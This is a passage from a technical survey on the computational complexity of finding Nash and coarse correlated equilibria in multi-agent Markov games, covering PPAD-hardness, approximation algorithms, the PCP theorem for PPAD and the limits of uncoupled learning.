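$$Q_{i,h}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,h+1}(s'), \qquad V_{i,h}(s) = \mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_{1,h}(s,\cdot), \dots, Q_{m,h}(s,\cdot)\big).$$

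At the last step, the stage game contains only immediate rewards, so no agent can gain by deviating from the stage game's equilibrium. One step earlier, the stage game also includes the rewards the agents will receive afterwards, and again no agent can gain by deviating. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the resulting Markov policies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

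The procedure calls the solver $HS$ times, so a game with $S = 100$ states and $H = 20$ steps needs 2,000 calls. The centralised method that Jin and colleagues describe uses a version of this procedure that estimates the rules of the game from play.

In a game that never ends, a computer can try to find the values by applying the same formula repeatedly, with discounting. The values always converge in a two-player zero-sum game, but they may not in a general-sum game, because a tiny change in them can make one equilibrium disappear and lead the solver to another with very different payoffs.

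A method that finds a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum Markov game cannot avoid solving general-sum one-shot games, because a one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and one step. Finding a Nash equilibrium in general-sum Markov games is therefore at least as hard as finding one in general-sum one-shot games.

### When the solver is a linear program

In two-player zero-sum games the solver is cheap. In the 1990s Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced minimax-Q, which uses the same kind of update but keeps only one table, $Q(s,a,o)$, where $o$ is the opponent's action. The value of a state is what the agent can guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent:

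$$V(s') = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s',a,o).$$

This is a linear program that finds the largest number $v$ and the probabilities $\pi(a)$ such that $\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s',a,o) \ge v$ for every opponent action $o$. In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is $v=0$ with probability one third on each move. The program has one constraint per opponent action and can be solved in polynomial time.

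Zero-sum games also remove the need for the other agent's values, which are the negatives of the agent's own, and the problem of choosing an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, derives from the minimax theorem that each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and that any two strategies that guarantee the players these payoffs form an equilibrium. The agents therefore can't miscoordinate by choosing strategies from different equilibria, as the drivers can in Chicken.

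Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning on a simplified soccer game, played on a 4-by-5 grid with five actions per player. Each method trained for a million steps, once against a random opponent and once against a copy of itself. Littman then froze the four policies and trained a new challenger against each. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against the challengers, and the Q-learning policies won none. A perfect policy would win 50%, because the game is symmetric. Q-learning finds deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

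Littman worried about how much computation it takes to solve a linear program in the innermost loop of a learning algorithm, but the linear program is unnecessary in games such as chess and Go, where players take turns and never need to randomise.

The restriction to two players matters because adding a third player can make any two-player general-sum game zero-sum without changing how hard it is to find its equilibria. The third player has only one action and receives the negative of the other two players' combined payoff.

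### Why general-sum games are harder

In a zero-sum game, an agent can plan for the worst case because its opponent gains what the agent loses. In a general-sum game, the opponent pursues its own payoff, so each agent's probabilities have to satisfy a condition on the other's payoffs. In Chicken, if one driver swerves with probability $p$, the other driver's expected payoff is $4p+2$ for swerving and $7p$ for driving on. The other driver randomises only if these are equal, which gives $p = 2/3$.

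A linear program can find the probabilities of a two-player equilibrium if we know each player's support, the set of actions that player uses with positive probability. Finding the supports is the hard part. With $n$ actions per player there are $(2^n-1)^2$ possible pairs of supports, which is 961 for five actions and about 1.1 trillion for twenty.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 avoids trying every combination of actions the players might mix over. It moves between points that are almost equilibria, where the equilibrium condition fails for at most one action, and each point determines the next. The path always ends at an equilibrium, but its length can be exponential in the number of actions.

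### The end-of-line problem

The best evidence that no fast method exists also involves paths too long to follow. It concerns a finite graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists only of separate lines and loops. Given a node where one line starts, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. Such a node must exist because the line has to end somewhere.

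The difficulty comes from the size of the graph. In the definition that *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) uses, each node has a name of $r$ bits, and the input is two circuits rather than the graph itself. $S$ computes the name of a node's successor and $P$ the name of its predecessor. An arrow leads from $u$ to $v$ if $S(u)=v$ and $P(v)=u$. The known start is $0^r$, with $P(0^r)=0^r \ne S(0^r)$. A solution is any node $v$ with $P(S(v)) \ne v$, or any node $v \ne 0^r$ with $S(P(v)) \ne v$.

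With three bits there are eight nodes. Suppose the arrows form the line 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, the loop 001 → 010 → 001 and the line 100 → 111. Then 110, 100 and 111 are all solutions, and following the arrows from 000 finds 110 in three steps. With 100 bits the line can have about $10^{30}$ nodes, and following it at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years, even though both circuits may fit on a page. An algorithm could analyse the circuits instead of following the line, but nobody has found one that is fast on every input.

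PPAD ("polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs") is the class of problems that can be translated into end-of-line in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium is in this class, roughly because near-equilibria can serve as nodes and equilibria as endpoints, as in the Lemke–Howson algorithm. But this shows only that finding a Nash equilibrium is no harder than end-of-line. The breakthrough was proving the opposite direction, that any end-of-line instance can be translated in polynomial time into a game, even a two-player game, whose Nash equilibria give solutions to that instance. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) credits this result jointly to two papers, one by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and the other by Chen, Deng and Teng.

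The translation uses fixed points, which are points that a function maps to themselves. Nash's existence theorem relies on the fact that a continuous function from a suitable region to itself must have a fixed point. The translation first builds a function whose fixed points occur only at the ends of lines. It then builds a game whose payoffs force the players' probabilities to represent a point and the function's value there, and in equilibrium the two must be equal.

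A fast equilibrium solver would also solve end-of-line and every other problem in PPAD. The same is true of a solver for approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, so "intractable" here means that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm.

The theory of NP-completeness doesn't fit the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium, because an NP-complete problem asks whether a solution exists, and a finite game always has an equilibrium. Roughgarden explains that this guarantee, along with the ease of checking a proposed equilibrium, makes the problem easier than an NP-complete one under standard assumptions.

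### What approximation buys

A faster search exists for two players with $N$ actions each if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a fixed error $\epsilon$ is acceptable. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta imagined drawing about $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and replacing it with a uniform mixture of those actions. With that many draws, the payoff of each of the other player's actions is likely to change only slightly, so the new strategies form an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium.

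The algorithm can't sample from the equilibrium, which is unknown. But the argument proves that some approximate equilibrium uses few actions, so the algorithm can check every small mixture. This takes $N^{O((\log N)/\epsilon^2)}$ steps, which is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with $N$. For scale, $N^{\log_2 N}$ is about $2^{99}$ for a thousand actions and $2^{397}$ for a million, while $2^N$ is $2^{1000}$ and $2^{1000000}$. The search is still impractical, because for a thousand actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ gives mixtures of about 700 actions, even before constant factors.

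Polynomial-time algorithms have to accept larger errors. An algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees an error of at most 0.5 in four steps:

1. Player 1 picks any action $x$.
2. Player 2 finds a best response $y$ to $x$.
3. Player 1 finds a best response $z$ to $y$.
4. Player 1 plays $x$ or $z$ with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 plays $y$.

Player 1 could gain at most 1 when it plays $x$, which is half the time, and nothing when it plays $z$. Player 2 is already playing a best response to $x$, so it could gain only when player 1 plays $z$. Therefore, neither can gain more than 0.5 on average.

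Later work brought the error down to 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393. The last of these algorithms, by Tsaknakis and Spirakis, repeatedly adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains until it can make no further progress, then constructs a better pair of strategies from that point. Its guarantee was the best for 15 years, until a refinement reached 1/3 in 2023. Sharper analysis cannot improve either guarantee, because each algorithm does as badly as its guarantee allows on some games. Li and Li reached about 0.3095 in 2026 by mixing the strategies in new ways at the end. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed their algorithm and developed the proof.

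An error of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, and when Nash value iteration uses such a solver, the errors at different steps add up. In an episode of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, values at the first step range up to 10, so the permitted error is about 3.1. At the second step it is about 2.8, and the total over all ten steps is about 17. An agent can earn at most 10 in the entire episode, so the guarantee is empty, as it already is for an episode of six steps.

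The problem gets harder with more players. For a fixed number $k$ of players, a known polynomial-time method guarantees an error of $1-1/k$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows, and any strategies have an error of at most 1. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to do much better. It translates a given game into one with more players, each of whom picks a sequence of joint actions from the original game. In each of several rounds, a filter reduces the total weight of the sequences, and a player earns 1 only if its sequence keeps its full weight throughout. Average payoffs are therefore close to 0. But unless the players' choices reveal a good approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could gain nearly 1 by switching to a sequence that almost certainly keeps its full weight. So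 a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed an error of 0.99 for every fixed number of players could be used to reach any smaller fixed error too.

### The exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD

For a fixed error such as 0.01, the usual assumption that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm isn't strong enough to rule out a fast solver. If the fixed-error problem were PPAD-hard, the quasi-polynomial search would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, which most theorists doubt is possible. Theorists therefore use a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, under which solving end-of-line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(M)}$, where $M$ is the length of the description of the two circuits. The tilde means the exponent may be smaller than $M$ by a factor polynomial in $\log M$.

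Under this hypothesis, Rubinstein proved in 2016 that finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with some fixed small error takes about $N^{\log N}$ time, which the search by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta nearly matches. Such proofs start from a network of $M$ small interactions and reduce it to a two-player game in which each action covers a block of about $\sqrt M$ participants. As in the birthday paradox, two random blocks of that size have about one interaction in common, so a single round of play tests about one interaction. The new game has about $N = 2^{\sqrt M}$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since $M$ is then about $(\log N)^2$, a problem that takes $2^M$ steps takes $2^{(\log N)^2} = N^{\log N}$ steps in terms of $N$.

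*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended the result to errors that shrink as the game grows, and found that even the $1/\epsilon^2$ in the exponent of the search's running time is close to optimal. The proof also assumes the PCP for PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but still treats it as a hypothesis.

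The hypothesis takes its name from the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which turned out to be false in October 2026. That hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that the time must grow like $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recount, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic need only

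$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but only slightly.

The version for PPAD is consistent with the new algorithms because its tilde already allows for savings of this size, as Deng and colleagues point out. Yorulmaz and colleagues write the assumption as $2^{\Omega(n)}$, with no logarithmic allowance, and the new algorithms refute this stricter version. One can express an end-of-line instance as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the size of the circuits, and the algorithms solve that formula in less time than the stricter version permits. The lower bound that Yorulmaz and colleagues take from the assumption is unaffected, since Rubinstein derived it from the version with the tilde.

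Further progress of the same kind would also weaken the lower bounds only slightly. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the 3-SAT hypothesis survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older, weaker hypothesis that rules out only running times of $2^{n^{1-\epsilon}}$. Similarly, if end-of-line took only $2^{M^{0.99}}$ steps, the reduction above would still give a lower bound of $N^{(\log N)^{0.98}}$ for computing an equilibrium. The new algorithms also don't bring practical solvers closer. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of one such type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

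### How much the hardness matters in practice

PPAD-hardness concerns only the worst case. If PPAD problems are hard, every fast solver fails on some games, but the games that arise in a particular learning problem may be easy. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) observes that people sometimes equate exponential worst cases with infeasibility. The games known to force Lemke–Howson onto very long paths come from a special geometric construction, and there is little reason to expect them in a grid world or a warehouse.

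Small games are also easy to solve. In a two-player game with five actions per player, like Littman's soccer, a computer can check all 961 pairs of supports. Doing this at each of a million updates may still be slow, and fictitious play, a common replacement for an exact solver, doesn't always converge, but these are engineering problems. Computing an equilibrium becomes prohibitively slow when there are many actions or many agents, and with many agents even writing down the stage game is infeasible.

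Some kinds of structure also make an equilibrium easier to compute. With a common reward, the joint action with the highest value is an equilibrium, so the solver only has to take a maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can delete cooperation for both players, since defection always gives a higher reward, and only one outcome is left. But structure in the rewards doesn't always carry over to the stage games, because a stage game also includes future values, which depend on how joint actions move the agents between states. The solver can instead compute a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which a linear program can find in any one-shot game, although the problem is hard again if the policies have to be stationary.

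Bounds on the number of episodes are useful even if they assume an oracle. The bound for the method that Jin and colleagues describe shows that a few agents can gather enough experience to find an equilibrium of a general-sum game, so the remaining difficulty is computation.

Anyone who uses such a method with an imperfect solver can also measure the solver's error. In each stage game, the error is the difference between an agent's expected payoff under the strategies the solver returned and the payoff of its best alternative action, both of which are easy to compute. The sum of the largest errors at each step of the episode limits how much an agent could gain by deviating in the whole game, apart from errors in the estimated rules. If the largest error is 0.01 at each of 20 steps, no agent can gain more than 0.2, apart from those errors. A heuristic solver with no general guarantee can therefore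 still produce a policy with a guaranteed limit on this gain, provided the solver happens to work on the games it is given.

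## Does a weaker equilibrium remove the need for the oracle?

A Nash equilibrium requires the agents to randomise separately. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) drops that requirement, so a linear program can replace the Nash solver. This is enough for games of fixed length with few agents, but not if the agents must also use the same policy at every time step.

### A linear program for the shared signal

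Suppose agent 1 chooses $a$ and agent 2 chooses $b$ in a one-shot game with payoffs $u_1(a,b)$ and $u_2(a,b)$. A mediator's scheme is a list of probabilities $x(a,b)$, one for each joint action. It is a CCE if the probabilities are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{a,b} x(a,b)\,u_1(a',b) \le \sum_{a,b} x(a,b)\,u_1(a,b) \quad \text{for every action } a' \text{ of agent 1},$$

$$\sum_{a,b} x(a,b)\,u_2(a,b') \le \sum_{a,b} x(a,b)\,u_2(a,b) \quad \text{for every action } b' \text{ of agent 2}.$$

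Each left-hand side is what an agent earns by committing to one action while the other agent still follows the mediator. Every condition is linear in the unknown $x(a,b)$. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy $x(a,b) = p(a)\,q(b)$, which a linear program can't include because it multiplies two unknowns. The program always has a solution, because every Nash equilibrium satisfies the conditions.

In Chicken, write S for swerving and D for driving on, with agent 1's action first. The four conditions simplify to

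$$x_{SS} \le 2x_{SD}, \qquad x_{SS} \le 2x_{DS}, \qquad 2x_{DD} \le x_{SD}, \qquad 2x_{DD} \le x_{DS}.$$

The solver can also maximise any linear objective. If it maximises the drivers' combined payoff, $12x_{SS} + 9x_{SD} + 9x_{DS}$, it finds the best correlated equilibrium from the first section, with $x_{SS} = 1/2$ and $x_{SD} = x_{DS} = 1/4$. Each driver has only two actions, so committing to one changes the driver's behaviour only when the mediator would have recommended the other. The conditions for a CCE and a correlated equilibrium are therefore the same in this game.

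With two agents and 20 actions each, the program has 400 unknowns and 40 incentive conditions, whereas there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of supports to search for a Nash equilibrium. But the program has one unknown for every joint action, so it too becomes infeasible with many agents.

### Backward induction with a CCE solver

In a known game with a finite horizon, a computer can run Nash value iteration with the linear program in place of the Nash solver. It starts from the last step and, for each step $h$ and state $s$, computes the values $Q_{i,h}(s,a)$ as before. It then solves the linear program with these values as payoffs, stores the resulting probabilities $x_{h,s}(a)$ and sets

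$$V_{i,h}(s) = \sum_a x_{h,s}(a)\, Q_{i,h}(s,a).$$

The result is a CCE of the whole game. Suppose no agent can earn more than $V_{i,h+1}$ from step $h+1$ on by committing to a policy of its own. If agent $i$ commits to action $a_i'$ at step $h$, it earns at most $\sum_a x_{h,s}(a)\,Q_{i,h}(s,(a_i',a_{-i}))$, which the linear program ensures is no more than $V_{i,h}(s)$. The same argument then applies one step earlier. The argument relies on a fresh signal at every step, because an agent could otherwise use earlier moves to predict what the others will do next.

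With two agents and five actions each, every linear program has 25 unknowns and 10 incentive conditions, so it is easy to solve. Each agent then needs a copy of the same table and a shared signal while they play.

The table needs an entry for each state at each step. For a game that never ends, the computer can stop play after a fixed number of steps, but with the 92 steps used in the first section's example, the policy is 92 times as large as a stationary one.

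This method also needs the rules of the game as input. Its guarantee holds from every state at every step, and Daskalakis and colleagues point out that no algorithm can learn a policy with that guarantee from play alone. Agents can learn only about states they reach often enough, so learning algorithms such as SPoCMAR, described in a later section, are designed to give a guarantee only from the distribution of starting states.

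### What goes wrong without a last step

A stationary policy is the same at every visit to a state. Consider an endless game with two states and $\gamma = 1/2$. Only agent 1 acts in state X, and only agent 2 acts in state Y. The active agent can hold, which earns it 1 and keeps the game in the same state, or pass, which earns it nothing and moves the game to the other state. Agent 1 also receives 4 whenever agent 2 holds, and agent 2 receives 4 whenever agent 1 passes.

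Backward induction from an artificial last step gives these choices:

| Steps left | Agent 1 in X | Agent 2 in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | hold |
| 2 | pass | hold |
| 3 | pass | pass |
| 4 | hold | pass |
| 5 | hold | hold |

The pattern then repeats every four steps, however long the game lasts. If agent 2 holds, agent 1 does better by passing, because it can then collect the 4s. If agent 1 passes, agent 2 does better by passing back, because agent 1 can then pass again. Agent 1 then does better by holding, and then so does agent 2.

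The only stationary equilibrium has agent 1 pass with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 2/5, which makes each agent indifferent between its two actions. If either probability changes, the other is no longer optimal, so a solver has to find both at once. Two equations are enough here, but a game with thousands of states can have thousands of probabilities that depend on each other circularly.

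### Turn-based games, where a CCE is a Nash equilibrium

A shared signal doesn't help in the game above, or in any other turn-based game, because in each state a single agent's action determines all rewards and the next state. If the agents in any stationary CCE of such a game instead randomise separately, with the same probabilities as before, neither the values nor what each agent could gain by deviating changes, so the new policy is a Nash equilibrium. Theorists call this equilibrium collapse.

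Daskalakis and colleagues use it to prove that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as the end-of-line problem from the previous section. Their result holds for two-player turn-based games with a fixed discount factor and a fixed permitted error.

The proof starts from generalized circuits. Each node holds a number between 0 and 1, which a gate computes from at most two other nodes, and the connections may form loops. Suppose node $a$ is the constant 1, node $b$ is $a - c$, and node $c$ is a copy of $b$. The only solution is $b = c = 1/2$, but evaluating the gates in order can't find it, since $b$ and $c$ depend on each other. In general, finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard.

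The reduction represents each node by a state of the game, and the node's value by the probability that the active agent chooses a particular action there. Rewards and transitions give that agent an incentive to choose the probability that the gate requires. An algorithm that finds a stationary CCE would therefore also solve the circuit.

### One agent controls every transition

This proof left open whether correlation makes the problem easier when it can affect play. In a single-controller game, both agents' actions affect the rewards, but only one agent, the controller, influences which state comes next. Farina and colleagues prove that finding a stationary Markov CCE in two-player single-controller games is PPAD-complete, meaning it is both PPAD-hard and in PPAD. The hardness result holds even with two actions per player, and for any constant discount factor from 1/16 up to but not including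 1.

Farina and colleagues explain why Hart and Schmeidler's proof that correlated equilibria exist in one-shot games doesn't extend to games with multiple states. The proof treats the mediator as one player in a zero-sum game against someone who looks for profitable deviations. It avoids the fixed-point theorems behind Nash's proof, so there was reason to expect an easier problem with multiple states too. But the conditions in different states are linked, so the zero-sum game doesn't split into separate problems for each state, and some of its solutions aren't equilibria of the original game.

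Collapse can't explain the hardness here. An existing learning method converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in single-controller games where collapse holds, so the hard instances must be games without collapse, unless PPAD problems are easy. The reduction therefore has to work even when the agents' actions are strongly correlated.

The construction starts from Pure-Circuit, in which each node is 0, 1 or undecided. Each node becomes a state where both agents choose 0 or 1. The node's value is 1 if the non-controller almost always chooses 1, 0 if it almost never does, and undecided otherwise. The next state depends on the controller's choice, so the two agents' frequencies have to agree, and the construction uses two devices to make them do so.

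In the copy gadget, the non-controller earns 1 whenever its action matches the controller's. Suppose the controller chooses 1 in 98% of visits to a state. Considering this state alone, the non-controller could match 98% of the time by always choosing 1, so it must match at least that often under the scheme. At most 2% of visits can be matches on 0, so the non-controller chooses 1 in at least 96% of them. If the controller chooses 1 only half the time, this argument doesn't limit how often the non-controller chooses 1, because it would have no reason to deviate from always choosing 1, always choosing 0 or matching perfectly.

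The second device, the **forcing gadget**, makes the controller's frequency close to 0 or 1. In the simplest version, the controller's immediate reward depends only on what the non-controller does, so the controller's own action affects its payoff only through the next state. If one action leads to a clearly better future, the controller must choose it almost always, since otherwise it could gain by always choosing that action.

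Consider a NOT gate in which the controller earns more in the input's state when the non-controller chooses 1 there. In the output's state, action 0 leads to the input's state, and action 1 leads to a state that the game never leaves, whose value lies between the input state's values for inputs 0 and 1. The controller therefore prefers action 0 if the input is 1 and action 1 if the input is 0. The copy gadget then transfers this choice to the non-controller. How often the non-controller chooses each action determines the controller's reward in the output's state and so provides the input for the next gate.

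Pure-Circuit also has a gate that copies a 0 or 1 input to both of its outputs. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. A game can implement this gate by comparing the input with two different thresholds, since an input close to one of them is clearly above or below the other.

An agent who leaves the scheme also leaves it in every state, so the non-controller may lose matches elsewhere when it corrects a failed copy. The construction has to make the correction profitable anyway. Farina and colleagues also work through a small circuit whose CCE gives a correct solution even though it is not close to a Nash equilibrium of the game.

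This hardness does not apply to two related problems. If the controller does not affect rewards, a computer can find a CCE for the other agents in each state and then solve an ordinary Markov decision process for the controller. If the agents may draw one seed before play and use it to choose among stationary policies, no-regret learning finds a CCE efficiently in single-controller games, although the result isn't a stationary Markov policy.

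### Gains from every state and gains on average

The hardness results come in two versions, depending on where the agents might gain by deviating. In a perfect stationary CCE, no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ from any state. In an average one, the limit applies to the expected gain when the game draws its starting state from a distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\left(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)\right) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

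Both papers proved that the perfect version is PPAD-hard at a fixed error without further assumptions. Hardness takes more work to prove for the average version, which tolerates large mistakes in a few states. Suppose a game has 1,000 equally likely starting states, and an agent could gain 0.1 from 50 of them and nothing from the others. The average gain is 0.005, but 5% of the circuit's gates may be wrong.

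If the permitted error is as small as 0.0001, no state can allow a gain of 0.1, so every gate must hold. Hardness for the average version therefore needed no new assumption when the error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Hardness for a fixed error needed a proof that circuits are hard to solve even if some gates may fail. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured this hardness in 2016, in what is called the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

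### The PCP theorem for PPAD

*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture precisely. The conjecture is that, for some constants $\tau > 0$ and $\delta > 0$, it is PPAD-hard to find node values that satisfy at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of a circuit's gates to within $\tau$. An addition gate, for example, is satisfied to within $\tau$ if its output differs from the sum of its inputs, capped at 1, by at most $\tau$. The solver can choose which gates to leave unsatisfied.

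The name refers to probabilistically checkable proofs. The PCP theorem for NP implies that it is hard to satisfy even nearly all the conditions in some 3-SAT problems. A checker can then detect a bad solution by testing a few conditions at random, because a constant fraction of them must fail.

Allowing some gates to fail can make a circuit trivial to solve. In the three-node example, ignoring the copying gate breaks the loop, so a solver can set $c = 0$ and then compute $b = 1$. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) uses the same idea to show that some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time once the permitted fraction of failures is large enough. Its algorithms remove gates until only small groups of nodes depend on each other in loops. Hard circuits must therefore have large loops that remain after any sufficiently small fraction of gates is removed.

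OpenAI proved the conjecture in the preprint *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*, which *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* cites with the date 25 September 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) dates the public release of OpenAI's collection of mathematical manuscripts to 6 October, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD.

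A quasilinear translation turns an end-of-line instance of size $M$ into a circuit that is larger than $M$ only by a factor polynomial in $\log M$. A translation to size $M^2$ would also prove PPAD-hardness, but it would give weaker lower bounds on running time. If solving end-of-line takes about $2^M$ steps, the quadratic translation implies only that solving a circuit of size $n$ takes about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, while the quasilinear one implies nearly $2^n$.

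For Markov games, the theorem removes the extra assumption from both results on average stationary CCE at a fixed error: the one by Daskalakis and colleagues for two-player turn-based games, and the one by Farina and colleagues for single-controller games. Farina and colleagues assumed the Pure-Circuit version of the conjecture, but Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) had proved the two versions equivalent in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*. They also list an earlier result for average stationary CCE in games with more players, which rested on the same conjecture. All these problems are now PPAD-hard without the extra assumption.

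The theorem also removes one of the two assumptions behind Golowich's lower bounds for approximate Nash equilibria, leaving only the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

A designer who needs stationary policies can compute them with a heuristic and then, as with an imperfect Nash solver, measure how much any agent could gain by deviating from them, which requires solving one Markov decision process per agent. Otherwise, the simplest option is to let the policy depend on the time step.

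Finding an equilibrium can also become hard again when the equilibrium must rule out more deviations. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete policy for each agent before play starts, and no agent can gain by changing its policy after learning the one it was given. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

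The table gives the known complexity when the computer has the complete rules of the game. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the game's description, which includes a payoff for every joint action.

| Policy class | Type of game | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate randomisation (Nash equilibrium) | One-shot, two players | PPAD-hard |
| Correlated (CCE) | One-shot | Polynomial, by linear programming |
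| Correlated, Markov, may change with the time step (CCE) | Finite horizon, or discounted with a cut-off | Polynomial, by backward induction |
| Correlated, may depend on history (CCE) | Finite horizon | Polynomial, for example with V-learning |
| Stationary Markov (perfect CCE) | Discounted, two players, turn-based or single-controller | PPAD-hard at a fixed error |
| Stationary Markov (average CCE) | Discounted, two players, turn-based or single-controller | PPAD-hard at a fixed error, by the PCP theorem for PPAD |
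| Stationary policies chosen by one seed before play (CCE) | Discounted, single-controller | Polynomial, by no-regret learning |
| Stationary Markov (CCE) | Discounted, single-controller, and the controller has no influence on rewards | Polynomial |
| Complete policies drawn before play (normal-form correlated equilibrium) | Markov games | PPAD-hard |

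## Can agents that do not know each other's rewards learn a Nash equilibrium?

PPAD-hardness limits even a computer that has the complete rules of a game. Agents that learn separately face another limit, because no agent has all the payoffs that determine the equilibrium. The results about this limit hold without unproved assumptions, even for agents with unlimited computing power. Most of these results concern a one-shot game that the same agents play repeatedly, but they carry over to Markov games because one-shot games are a special case.

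### An equilibrium strategy that depends on someone else's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider agents that continuously adjust their mixed strategies by rules of the form

$$\dot x_i = F_i(x; u_i).$$

Here $x$ lists every agent's current strategy, $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff function, and $\dot x_i$ is how fast and in what direction agent $i$ changes its strategy. The rule is uncoupled because the other agents' payoff functions don't appear in it. Without this restriction, convergence would be easy in a game with a single equilibrium $x^*$, since the rule $\dot x = x^* - x$ moves everyone straight towards it. That rule isn't uncoupled, because an agent needs everybody's payoffs to work out $x^*$.

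Their main result is that no uncoupled rule of this form converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with one equilibrium. One of their proofs uses three agents in a circle, each with actions A and B. Agent 1's successor is agent 2, agent 2's is agent 3, and agent 3's is agent 1. An agent earns 0 if it plays the same action as its successor. If their actions differ, agent $i$ earns $a_i$ for playing A and 1 for playing B, where each $a_i$ is close to 1.

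Three agents with two actions can't all differ from their successors, so the agents have to randomise. Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays A. Agent $i$ randomises only if both of its actions pay the same:

$$a_i(1 - x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{i+1} = \frac{a_i}{1+a_i}.$$

Agent 2's equilibrium probability therefore depends on $a_1$, which appears only in agent 1's payoffs. If $a_1$ rises from 1 to 1.1, agent 2 has to play A with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, although its own payoffs and the other two agents' equilibrium strategies have not changed.

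Suppose a rule converges to the equilibrium in all these games. Consider the game in which every $a_i$ is 1, and let agents 1 and 3 play A half the time while agent 2 plays it with some other probability $y$ near 1/2. These strategies are the equilibrium of the game with $a_1 = y/(1-y)$, so the rule must keep agent 2 at $y$ in that game. Agent 2 has the same payoffs in both games, so the rule must also keep it at $y$ in the original game, where it should return to 1/2. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) explains that the agent can't distinguish its own game from nearby games in which a different strategy is correct. The same holds for the other two agents, so no agent corrects its own deviation.

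Such a system can't be stable in the sense Hart and Mas-Colell require for convergence, which includes small deviations dying out at an exponential rate. Near the equilibrium, a matrix of partial derivatives describes how each agent's speed depends on each agent's deviation. Its diagonal entries, which measure how an agent reacts to its own deviation, are all zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they add up to zero. They therefore can't all have negative real parts, as exponential decay requires.

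For example, suppose each agent lowers its probability of playing A at a rate equal to the amount by which its successor's probability of A exceeds 1/2. This is sensible because A gives less reward when the successor plays it too often. The eigenvalues are −1 and about 0.5 ± 0.87i, so the strategies spiral away from the equilibrium, and a small deviation doubles about every 1.4 units of time.

Earlier negative results assumed that agents move towards higher payoffs. This proof assumes nothing about the agents' motives, so the missing information alone causes the failure. Some uncoupled rules do converge to correlated equilibria, and Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly suggest a conservation law, under which either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule must include some coordination.

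Their theorem covers only smooth, deterministic learning rules without memory. Agents that remember the past or randomise their search can learn a Nash equilibrium, but they may need a very long time.

### Counting rounds as messages

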